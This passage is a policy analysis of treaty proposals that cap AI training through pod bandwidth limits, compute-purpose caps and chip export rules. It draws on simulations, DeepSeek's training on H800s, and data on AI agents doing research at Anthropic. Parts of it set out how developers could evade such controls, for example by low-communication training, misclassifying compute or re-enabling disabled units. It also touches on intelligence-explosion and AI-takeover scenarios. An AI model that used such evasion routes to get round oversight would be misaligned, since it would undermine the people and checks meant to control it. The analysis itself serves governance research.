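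A treaty can therefore no longer treat a link of a few gigabits a second as proof that two clusters are working separately. An American reporting rule proposed in 2024 counted only clusters with connections above 300 Gb/s, a threshold that now looks far too high. Scher and colleagues' threshold of 25 Gb/s is also above the bandwidth Google used, but their draft has a second test that still works in theory, because it counts chips that work together on a job as one group whatever links them. Lucid Computing's limit of 1 Gb/s is also above the requirement Google simulated, so its proposal would have to rely on the pod's memory to restrict larger models, as the design partly does.

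### Links of internet speed

Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a simulation to test the institute's own treaty draft. The simulated developer has about two years to train one model across many groups of chips, which are linked by 100 Mb/s connections and each stay within the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Rahman estimates that $1.6 million of hardware would be enough to pass 10²⁴ FLOP, $31 million to pass 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion to pass 10²⁶.

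The lowest of these figures says little about low-communication training. One group of 16 H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years by itself, and the simulated run used only two. The run of 10²⁵ FLOP is better evidence, because it needed 34 groups. Rahman repeated it with different connections:

| Connection of each group | Megabytes a second | Cost of hardware for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | 125 | $12.9 million |
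| 300 Mb/s | 37.5 | $18.6 million |
| 100 Mb/s | 12.5 | $30.7 million |
| 30 Mb/s | 3.75 | $118.6 million |
| 10 Mb/s | 1.25 | $2.79 billion |

At 100 Mb/s, the developer pays about three times what a single cluster would cost. That speed is close to the 13.1 MB/s (about 105 Mb/s) that Scher and Thiergart assumed a low-communication run needs. Below 30 Mb/s, the cost rises sharply. Their proposed limit of 1 Mb/s is a tenth of the lowest speed in the table.

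The larger simulated runs also waste much of their computing. Models trained by separate groups diverge, and averaging many of them loses part of what each has learned. In the run that matched the training of Llama 3.1 405B, only 15% of the computing was useful. Small groups also have little memory, so the developer ends up training too small a model on too much text. Rahman estimates that the $3.8 billion run, which would exceed a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, would produce a model no better than a well-planned central run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

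Rahman fitted the simulation to experiments with at most 16 groups and 16 billion weights, then extended it to up to 250 times as many groups. The costs at the top of the range are therefore guesses, as Rahman largely acknowledges. The result at 10²⁵ FLOP requires a much smaller extrapolation, to about twenty times the computation used to train Covenant-72B.

Rahman's conclusion that capping bandwidth is not a practical remedy concerns internet connections in general, including those of ordinary households, which governments could hardly cap. It does not address capped pods. As Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out, Rahman asks whether inspectors can safely ignore chips with only an internet connection, while they themselves ask what happens when inspectors hold known chips to much slower links. Inspectors can no longer safely ignore the internet-connected chips. Rahman recommends a register of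 chips, rewards for whistleblowers and inspections at short notice, and would have the treaty's limit count memory as well as computing speed. By Rahman's estimate, the memory rule would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ run by about half.

### Links far below internet speed

All the runs described so far used links much faster than the proposed limit of 1 Mb/s. Averaged over a whole round, a Covenant-72B participant sent about 1.6 MB/s, 13 times the limit. If it downloaded everyone else's changes, it received about 30 MB/s, about 240 times the limit. At 1 Mb/s, every 20 minutes of computing would require more than four hours of uploading and three and a half days of downloading.

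The next table applies the same savings to training Llama 3.1 405B in pods of 128 H100s, a run that takes 67 days on fast links. The first row uses the 2,200-fold saving that Covenant-72B achieved, and the second uses Scher and Thiergart's allowance. The third assumes that developers could combine SparseLoCo's compression with the 500-step interval of 2023, for a saving of about 36,500-fold, without harming the model. No published run has come close to that saving at this size. All three rows favour the developer because they assume that a pod receives no more data than it sends.

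| Saving over ordinary training | Data rate needed | Time at 1 Mb/s | Time at 8 Mb/s | Time at 1 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,200-fold | 60 MB/s | 87 years | 11 years | 67 days |
| 10,000-fold | 13.1 MB/s | 19 years | 2.4 years | 67 days |
| 36,500-fold | 3.6 MB/s | 5 years | 8 months | 67 days |

Published methods have made the 1 Gb/s limit ineffective against a run of this kind. The 1 Mb/s limit still works, even on the most generous assumption. The 8 Mb/s limit (the 1 MB/s threshold from Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test) works against anything demonstrated so far, but would fail if the two savings could be combined.

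### How long would a developer wait?

Defenders of bandwidth limits reply that a slow run is as good as a prevented one. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, for example, don't regard longer training as a major concern, because a reasonable limit would slow it about a hundredfold. Whether that is enough depends on how long a developer is willing to wait, for which Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

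Here T is the longest training run worth starting, and the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. When these rates are high, a developer who starts later with better chips and more money will overtake one who started early. At today's rates, T is about four and a half months.

A treaty that worked would increase T, because a forbidden run stays worthwhile for longer when the field advances more slowly. Rahman assumes that under Scher and colleagues' draft, hardware would improve by 6% a year and software by 50%, while spending would grow by 3%, which makes T about two years. With that limit, every run in the 1 Mb/s column would still take too long, but the 10,000-fold run at 8 Mb/s would exceed the limit only slightly.

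A developer willing to train for longer also needs fewer pods. At half their peak speed, 128 H100s perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, so 25 such pods could in principle reach 10²⁶. That is not many more than the 20 groups that trained Covenant-72B together, so drift between groups would hinder training less under a treaty that allows large pods than it does in Rahman's simulation of small ones. Such a treaty would have to rely mainly on the slow link between pods.

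### Tightening the limit

If training methods improve, inspectors can lower the limit. Scher and Thiergart think better methods are unlikely to ever close the gap between gradients and text completely.

The bandwidth limit can't be lower than what serving needs, though, which may be 1.4 MB/s for a busy rack of 72 recent chips. At that limit, a training run would take at least ten times its normal length only if developers cut communication by less than about 9,400-fold. Covenant-72B cut it 2,200-fold, so a further fourfold improvement would roughly reach that threshold. Little more than a year earlier, INTELLECT-1 had cut it about 200-fold by using 8-bit numbers and taking 100 steps between exchanges. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but another elevenfold gain over a similar period would take the reduction well past 9,400-fold.

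Compressing text helps more than lowering the limit alone. At one bit per token, the same rack would need only 90 KB/s, and training methods would have to cut communication about 146,000-fold before a run took less than ten times its normal length. That is 66 times the reduction achieved with Covenant-72B.

### Restricting the research

Some drafts try to stop the methods from improving. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on training across unmonitored sites, which would include work on DiLoCo's successors.

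Much of this research is already public. *OpenDiLoCo* came with open-source software, and Lidin and colleagues released Covenant-72B's weights and described their method in full. A ban could slow further work, but people would still have what they had already downloaded.

The work also has uses unrelated to hiding or scattering chips. Google developed its latest version mainly to cope with hardware failures, which become routine in very large clusters. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips by Douillard, Rush and colleagues, the new method kept 88% of computing time productive, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could drop failed machines and continue. Even a company with a single data centre has reason to want that improvement. That reason would weaken if a treaty stopped large training runs, but under a high ceiling, such as 10²⁷ FLOP, developers would still want more reliable training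 and would resist the restriction.

Rahman does not expect a complete halt even under the strict draft. Rahman assumes that software efficiency would grow by 50% a year, a rate chosen after corresponding with the draft's authors. It now triples each year. If savings in communication also grew by 50% a year, which is only a guess, the fourfold margin would last about three and a half years. With compressed text, it would last about ten years.

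## The objection that serving capacity itself produces new capability

Even if the slow links prevent anyone from training a large model across capped pods, the permitted chips could still advance AI. Pre-training, the long run in which a model learns to predict text, is only the first stage of development. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning, let it compute for longer on hard questions, and use it for AI research. These later steps depend heavily on running trained models, which the treaties are meant to allow.

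### Learning from its own attempts

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and a training step adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Scher and colleagues count this process as training, but generating the attempts uses the same computation that chips perform when serving customers.

Figures for DeepSeek-R1 give a rough idea of how the work divides. In DeepSeek's production system, each chip writes about 1,850 tokens a second, or one every 0.54 milliseconds. The model uses about 37 billion weights for each token, so training on that token takes six times as many operations, about 2.2 × 10¹¹. At 40% of the chip's peak speed on 16-bit numbers, that takes

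2.2 × 10¹¹ ÷ (0.4 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 0.56 milliseconds.

A developer who learned from every attempt would therefore spend about half the chips' time generating text. If only one attempt in four were useful, generation would take four-fifths of the time. The real share could be higher, because few systems generate text as efficiently as DeepSeek's.

Developers rarely publish how much of their training computation goes to reinforcement learning, so the size of this gap in the treaties is uncertain. The evidence on results is indirect. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the growth rate changing in April 2024. This roughly coincided with a shift towards reinforcement learning and towards reasoning models, which write out long working before answering.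 The timing suggests that both may have contributed, but it can't separate their effects.

A bandwidth limit still obstructs reinforcement learning across many pods. After an update, every copy of the model that generates attempts needs the new weights, and a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes 75 days to load at 1 Mb/s. How much this would slow a real run is unknown. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test it, and they describe their analysis as a starting point for future work.

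### Small changes to a large model

The 75-day figure is for training that changes every weight. Some methods change only a small fraction of the weights, or add a few new ones and leave the rest unchanged, which reduces the traffic proportionally.

In Scher and Thiergart's calculation, ordinary training sent 1.5 million times as much data as serving, or about 150 times as much after their allowance for low-communication methods. If a developer changed only one weight in a thousand, the ratio for ordinary training would fall to 1,500. The ratio for low-communication training would fall below one, so training would need less bandwidth than serving, and no limit on the data rate could block training while allowing serving. Nobody has shown that the two savings multiply in full, but the 150-fold margin would disappear even if they combined much less effectively.

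It is less clear how much a small update can achieve. It can change how a model uses its existing knowledge, but it presumably can't add a large body of new knowledge, because a few numbers can store only a little information. A treaty that prevented large pre-training runs would still block that kind of progress. Scher and colleagues' ceiling of 10²³ FLOP on further training of old models also applies to small updates, but inspectors would need some way other than a traffic meter to learn what the chips were computing.

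### More computation for each question

A finished model can also do better without any change to its weights. It can write a longer chain of reasoning, or it can make many attempts and keep the best. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 5% of its attempts and a computer can check the answers. Fifty independent attempts then succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

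The method takes fifty times as much computation to serve. It works less well when attempts repeat the same mistake or when nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, and it fails entirely on problems the model never solves. Within those limits, even if a treaty freezes a model's weights, the owner can still make the model more capable by assigning more chips to each question, without exceeding any cap on computing speed.

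AI companies already use their models more intensively than the public can. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's loose figure of 10,000 times as much computation.

A model's good answers can also be used as training data. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a rule that would require companies to use all their computation to serve outside customers. The rule would amount to a pause, since no chips would remain for training. But a company could stockpile generated data before the rule took effect, and its engineers could keep finding more efficient ways to run models. For a looser rule that reserves 70% of computation for customers, AI Futures Project proposes that companies also agree not to train on customers' data or buy text written by other firms' AI.

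### Models that do AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an estimate of how much of its own research AI performs. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this figure, the oversight of AI agents and the division of computing capacity. Claude led 26% of the research and development work in August, up from 1% in March, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

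About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. In the *ISER-MoE* test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips handled 2,626 requests at once, so about a dozen such racks could run 30,000 agents on that model. Claude's size is not public, but even if it needs ten times as much hardware, the total comes to fewer than 10,000 chips, a tiny part of what a country could legally keep for serving.

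How much these agents speed up progress is in dispute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative.

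Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more. Part of the acceleration would then come from those extra chips. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45

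Labour here includes work by both people and AI. If labour grows tenfold and research computation stays the same, progress becomes 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times faster. Now suppose that a treaty also cuts the computation available for experiments to a tenth. Progress would still be slightly faster than at the start, because

10^0.55 × 10^−0.45 ≈ 1.26.

The exponents are assumptions, and the formula may not hold for changes this large. But it shows the weakness of restricting training hardware and leaving serving alone, which takes away one input to research while the other can keep growing.

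A ban on large training runs would delay the use of any improvements the agents found. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the result a software overhang. Unused improvements accumulate, and capability could jump when governments allow training again or when somebody steals the methods.

The overhang also weakens the training ceilings. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, it would take a little over four years for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP to match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP from the start of the treaty. If AI research by served models doubled the pace, it would take about two years. At the 50% a year that Rahman assumes under a working ban on research, it would take 11 years. METR's estimate of a doubling covers every source of progress at one company, so applying it to software alone is a guess. Still, how long the ceiling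 remains useful depends more on whether governments can enforce the research ban than on the speed of the links.

### Limiting computation by its purpose

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes restricting what companies use their chips for. Each company would log all its computation, sort it by purpose and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. The company would then cap the share that goes to making AI more capable.

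The log would record the chip type and the hours for every job. A research entry would also identify the person responsible, the code and the datasets. An entry for a customer's request would also give the account, the model, the amount of text and whether any of that text is used for training. It would include a transcript unless the company has promised the customer not to keep one.

The table shows the categories, with an example of how a company might divide its computation before and after a cut.

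| Category | What it covers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Answering outside requests | 19% | 51% |
| Capabilities research | Experiments, training, data generation, the agents that assist with these, and customer traffic later used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Other research | Work with little effect on capability, such as some safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Safeguards | Models that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
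| Idle | Spare, broken or newly installed chips | 7% | 7% |

Any work that makes models more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. The attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning fall under the cap, and so do agents that design new training methods. Under a bandwidth limit, both would count as serving.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. Under Greenblatt's formula, a cut from 66% to 15% would roughly halve the speed of software progress if labour stayed the same, or reduce it to less than a quarter if labour fell in proportion. The true effect would probably lie in between, because the cap would reduce the work done by AI agents but not by people.

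They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. Governments would have to use that year to set up a more durable arrangement, such as Plan A from *AI 2040* or Plan S, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed international agreement.

### What auditors would need to see

Auditing a project's purpose is more intrusive than checking the switch on a slow network link, which an inspector can do without learning anything about the operator's models. The auditor has to examine code, datasets and some transcripts, which companies guard closely, and then decide whether the project makes AI more capable. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no precise definition of what counts as doing so.

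The proposal's web edition, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), suggests a public report every two weeks that describes perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company says do not advance capability. It calls the basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies under pressure could misclassify work or use computing capacity outside their own accounts. It estimates that further checks could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computation, a company that reports using 15% to advance capability might be using 21%.

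Penalties for false reports would help within one country, where courts can punish executives and protect whistleblowers, but rival governments can't rely on each other's courts. The AI Futures Project therefore expects an international version to need more access for auditors and stronger checks in the hardware, including retrofits that restrict chips to inference. Domestic and international rules both need an inventory of chips.

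AI Futures Project acknowledges that a constant cap also gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, although a slowdown would be more valuable later. An alternative is a deployment lag, which would let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as similar to lags or slightly better, but would prefer to combine the two, so that the cap slows research immediately and the lag has more effect later.

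The benefit also depends on how companies use the freed chips. Anthropic devoted about 6% of its research computation to safety in a sample week in July 2026, according to KSL. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models what happens if companies move computation from customers to safety research early on. An assumed 75% chance of catastrophe falls to 51%, and an assumed 25% chance falls to 14%. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point at the model's baseline budget. These results depend on how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured, but they suggest that giving most of the freed chips to customers, as in Larsen and Dean's example, may waste part of the benefit.

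### How late a serving-only rule could start

A serving-only rule preserves whatever models exist when it takes effect, including unreleased ones, which are often more capable than public ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments would also need to control inference once a dangerous model existed. They judge that their agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but warn that more capable AI or new development methods could weaken it.

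Models in mid-2026 were probably still below that level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

If such a rule had started in March 2026, when Claude led 1% of Anthropic's research, people would still have directed nearly all the work that continued. A rule that started at the end of 2026 would still prevent large pre-training runs, but models that can do much of the research towards their successors would remain in service. The rule could hold back frontier AI for a few years if governments also restricted that research.

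The next threshold is what AI Futures Project calls the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI. The project's staff give median forecasts ranging from 2027 to 2030. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's figures in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The extrapolation is based on a few months of data from one company.

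Limits on hardware may do little if an agreement begins during an intelligence explosion. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* says "all bets are off" in that case, because AI that quickly invents new algorithms might not need the communication that bandwidth limits block.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that the network equipment would take two years to put in place, so governments that began work at the end of 2026 might have it by late 2028. That would be early enough if the Automated Coder arrives in 2029 or 2030, but too late if the shorter forecasts are right. AI Futures Project warns that until the equipment is ready, governments that wanted a reliable pause might have to switch off most of their AI chips. Doing so would give up much of the serving that the rule was meant to protect.

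## What export controls on capped chips have shown

Since 2022 the United States has allowed companies to sell China only AI chips that stay within certain technical limits. This is the nearest thing to a real trial of supplying a state with capped hardware, but it differs from a treaty because Washington imposed the limits without China's consent, they bind only one side, and no inspector checks what Chinese companies do with the chips. The record is good evidence of how chipmakers and engineers respond to a technical limit, but weaker evidence of how a country would behave under limits it had agreed to.

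### The bandwidth test and the H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, set the first limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). From October 2022, a company needed a licence to send China a chip that met both a connection threshold and a computing threshold. The chip's links to other chips, not counting memory, had to be able to carry at least 600 GB/s. Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, had to reach 4,800, which is the score of a chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. By default, the bureau would refuse most applications.

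An H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the threshold. But a chip needed a licence only if it met both tests, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links, and sold them in China. Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, put the H800's links at 400 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s for the H100. The H800 is as fast as the H100 on the shorter numbers that AI developers use. It is slower on 64-bit numbers, which matter in scientific computing but hardly at all in AI.

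A year later the bureau dropped the test on links. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced the change, citing public comments, recent technology and the bureau's own analysis of the first rule. The revised rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), adds that some chips outside the first rule could train AI models nearly as well as those inside it. (In one reply to a commenter the bureau wrote that it was keeping the bandwidth test, but the new thresholds contain none.)

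Under the revised rule, a chip that scores at least 4,800 needs a licence regardless of its links to other chips. A data-centre chip also needs one if it scores at least 1,600 and its score per square millimetre of silicon, called performance density, is at least 5.92. The density limit stops buyers from assembling many small chips into the equivalent of a restricted one. For certain chips just below these thresholds, the exporter must notify the government, which has 25 days to object. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials expected the new rule to stop sales of the A800 and H800.

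By then the H800 had been on sale for nearly seven months, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Chinese companies had used the time to build up stocks.

### DeepSeek's run on reduced links

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million chip-hours. Most of that went into pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 54 days. The well-known $5.6 million cost assumes each chip rents for $2 an hour and leaves out all earlier research and test runs.

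Each H800 could send 200 GB/s to the other chips in its eight-chip server. DeepSeek gave each chip its own 50 GB/s network card for reaching other servers, to make up for the reduced speed of the links inside the server. It avoided tensor parallelism during training because that method depends most on fast links inside a server. It also wrote a schedule called DualPipe, which lets the chips exchange data for one part of a batch while they compute another.

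The engineers also adapted the model. In each layer, V3 sends a token to eight of 256 experts. If those experts were on eight different servers, the token would cross the slower network eight times. DeepSeek put 32 experts on each of eight servers and restricted every token to experts on at most four of them, so a token crosses the network no more than four times. Faster links inside each server then carry it to the right chips. Sending these tokens as 8-bit numbers halved the traffic again.

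During DeepSeek's training, up to 20 of the H800's 132 processor cores handled communication instead of arithmetic. If training takes six operations per weight per token, the chips averaged about 35% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, compared with about 39% for Meta's H100s, which had full-speed links, on Llama 3.1 405B. The true loss was probably larger than that difference, because DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast. But DeepSeek's model also had many experts, which makes a model harder to run efficiently, so the slower links may not explain the whole loss.

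V3 was cheap to train mostly because it uses only a small part of its weights for each token, which has nothing to do with the links between chips. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training V3 takes 250 billion operations per token, about a tenth of what Llama 3.1 405B takes.

A shortage of chips seems to have hurt DeepSeek more than slow links between them. Its network design could connect 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000. IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" and that money has never been the problem.

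### A cut in the wrong place

V3 shows that halving the speed of a chip's links does little to prevent training. It says much less about the proposed limit of 1 Mb/s per pod, and the size of the cut is only part of the reason. The American rule slowed the links between neighbouring chips, which a treaty would leave at full speed inside a pod. It left the network between servers alone, and DeepSeek used that network to compensate. A treaty would restrict exactly this traffic. The network cards of 128 H800s can together send

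128 × 50 GB/s = 6.4 TB/s,

which is about 50 million times the proposed limit. At 1 Mb/s, a single uncompressed gradient for V3 would take 124 days to leave a pod, more than twice as long as the entire pre-training run.

DeepSeek's techniques ran communication between chips at the same time as computation, or reduced the amount of communication by small factors. Other methods reduce it by factors of thousands, but DeepSeek did not use them for V3, so its success is not evidence that those methods would defeat a treaty.

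### A slow chip with fast memory

After the 2023 revision, Nvidia designed the H20 for China. It computes more slowly than the H100 but has more and faster memory. Nvidia could also restore the full-speed links between chips, since the revised rule no longer limited their speed.

| Chip | 16-bit operations a second | Links to other chips | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 trillion | 900 GB/s | 80 GB | 3.4 TB/s |
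| H800 | 989 trillion | 400 GB/s | 80 GB | 3.4 TB/s |
| H20 | 148 trillion | 900 GB/s | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| H200 | 989 trillion | 900 GB/s | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |

The H20 scores 148 × 16 = 2,368. For a chip of its size, the duty to notify the government began at 2,400.

Somala's *Ban the H20* says the H20 can generate text about 20% faster than the H100, which is roughly its advantage in memory bandwidth. Somala adds that chips typically use only about 10% of their arithmetic capacity when generating tokens. For an H100 that is about 99 trillion operations a second, and the H20 can supply more than that. The H20 is slower at reading prompts. At peak speed, eight H20s would need two seconds to read a 32,768-token prompt with DeepSeek-R1, while eight H100s would need a third of a second.

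For training, a buyer needs nearly seven H20s to match the arithmetic throughput of one H100. By IFP's figures, Chinese companies had 1.3 million H20s on order in 2025 for about $16 billion, or roughly $12,300 each. Matching one H100 would therefore take about $82,000 worth of H20s, compared with about $31,000 for an H100-equivalent at 2025 prices, which makes training two to three times as expensive. The difference would matter to a company that could choose its chips, but it would hardly stop a government limited to H20s.

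A large number of chips can also make up for their slow speed. If the buyers had linked all 1.3 million chips and run them at half their peak speed, they could have completed a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 12 days.

### Should the United States have sold it?

IFP and Somala both wanted a ban on H20 exports. Like critics of serving-only treaties, they argue mainly that running models is now a way to develop better ones. IFP adds that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so each H20 took up factory capacity that could have produced a better chip for an American or allied buyer. China also lacked a good substitute. IFP put Huawei's 910C at about 60% of the H100's serving performance and thought that stocks of restricted parts might be enough for only about a million 910Cs.

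Somala also argues that a ban on serving chips has to come early. Computing speed roughly triples every two years, while memory bandwidth grows only 1.6-fold, so an old chip stays useful for serving long after it is obsolete for training. Any H20 already delivered would keep working for years.

Some of the numbers in this case are less impressive than they look. IFP calls the order more than six times the size of xAI's 200,000-chip cluster, but this compares only the number of chips. In computing speed, the order's 1.3 million H20s equal about 195,000 H100s. Somala suggests that China could do twice as much serving as the United States with a fifteenth of the hardware if its software were thirty times as efficient, but American companies can adopt the same savings because DeepSeek published its methods and weights.

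The argument for selling American chips to China is about what China would do without them. Companies that commented on the 2022 rule warned that it had already helped Chinese suppliers and would drive foreign customers to design products without American parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded that Chinese producers might try to fill the gap. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Nvidia can also spend the revenue from sales to China on its next chips.

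Both sides could be partly right, since a ban would have reduced China's serving capacity for some years and also strengthened its reasons to build its own chips. But the argument for selling assumes that China would keep buying if the United States let it.

### Reversals in Washington and Beijing

The United States halted H20 exports in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. IFP reports that Washington based its objection on an older rule about supercomputers, the closest thing in American export law to a cap on clusters.

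That rule requires a licence to supply chips for a Chinese computer that can perform 200 quadrillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, or half as many on 64-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is a little less than half the volume of an Olympic swimming pool. IFP calculates that one such space could hold about 2,700 H20s, so the buyers would have needed some 500 separate data centres to use their order legally. IFP thought Tencent, one of the buyers, had probably broken the limit already, because training one of its models on a cluster small enough to comply would have taken at least four months. Tencent had not published the training time, and without inspectors, outsiders could only infer the cluster's size from the model trained on it.

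After the US government allowed H20 sales to China again, Chinese officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator also summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied.

Later that year the United States approved the H200 for export to China. The chip computes as fast as the H100 and has far more memory, so the approval largely ended the experiment in selling deliberately weakened chips. Technopolis News describes an arrangement that routed the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

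In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of the chips so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China was also controlling imports, and in August it allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under case-by-case licences (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China. James reports that Chinese-made chips dominated the home market by then.

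Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H100-generation chips in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The company announced on 17 November 2026 that it had stopped these sales.

Two days later a new American rule took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, wherever the data centre is. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass chips on. The Bureau of Industry and Security had asked for comments on rented computing in October 2023, so this gap stayed open for three years after officials identified it.

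China wanted its own chip industry before 2022, and it restricted the strong H200 as well as the weak H20, so its response does not prove that weaker chips caused its drive for self-sufficiency. But permission to buy chips did not persuade China to rely on imports, and Washington's repeated reversals gave it little reason to do so.

### A quota for each country

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to limit the quantity of chips exported as well as the types. Its AI Diffusion Framework sorted countries into three tiers. Some 18 close allies could import almost freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely shut out. Most other countries received a quota of 790 million points each through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s at 15,824 points per chip. Approved companies could import more, though IFP notes that one type of approval required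 them to be able to verify where their chips were. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the framework.

The quotas never took effect, so they provide no evidence about compliance. A country that put its full quota of 50,000 H100s in one cluster and ran them at half their peak speed could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 47 days. A quota of this size would therefore limit a country's total capacity but still allow it to train a frontier model of 2025.

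The unit used to measure a quota also affects which chips buyers choose. If a treaty set a single quota on total computing speed for all AI chips, a country allowed 50,000 H100s could instead buy about 334,000 H20s. The H20s would have eight times the total memory and could generate text for far more users. A quota on computing speed alone would therefore favor chips suited to serving models, at least for countries that could afford the extra hardware.

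### Writing a definition that holds

Nvidia designed each chip for China to fall just outside the export rule then in force. Negotiators who set a technical limit in a treaty should expect the same, even from companies that obey it fully. The 2022 rule made this easy because a chip was exempt if either its computing speed or its link speed was below the threshold. A definition of inference-grade hardware should require a chip to stay within every limit. If a treaty capped computing speed at 300 trillion operations a second and links at 600 GB/s, the H800 would exceed the first cap and the H20 the second, though each met the American rule of its day.

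The H20 is nonetheless fairly close to what such a treaty would need. It performs about 1.5 trillion operations a second for each gigabyte of memory, while the H100 performs about 12 trillion. To meet a limit of one trillion, Nvidia would have had to cut the H20's speed by only another third. A leading manufacturer can evidently make such chips and sell hundreds of thousands of them. Drafters would have to specify whether the maker must remove the surplus arithmetic units or may just disable them, because a government might find a way to switch disabled units back on.

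The order for 1.3 million H20s shows that limits on each chip need to be paired with limits on groups of chips. The limit on performance density stops a buyer from replacing one large chip with several small ones, but it does not restrict the number of chips in a building. The supercomputer rule does restrict that number, but it failed because no one was there to check compliance. A limit on bandwidth at the edge of the pod would also close the loophole that DeepSeek used, because adding network cards inside the pod would not get around it.

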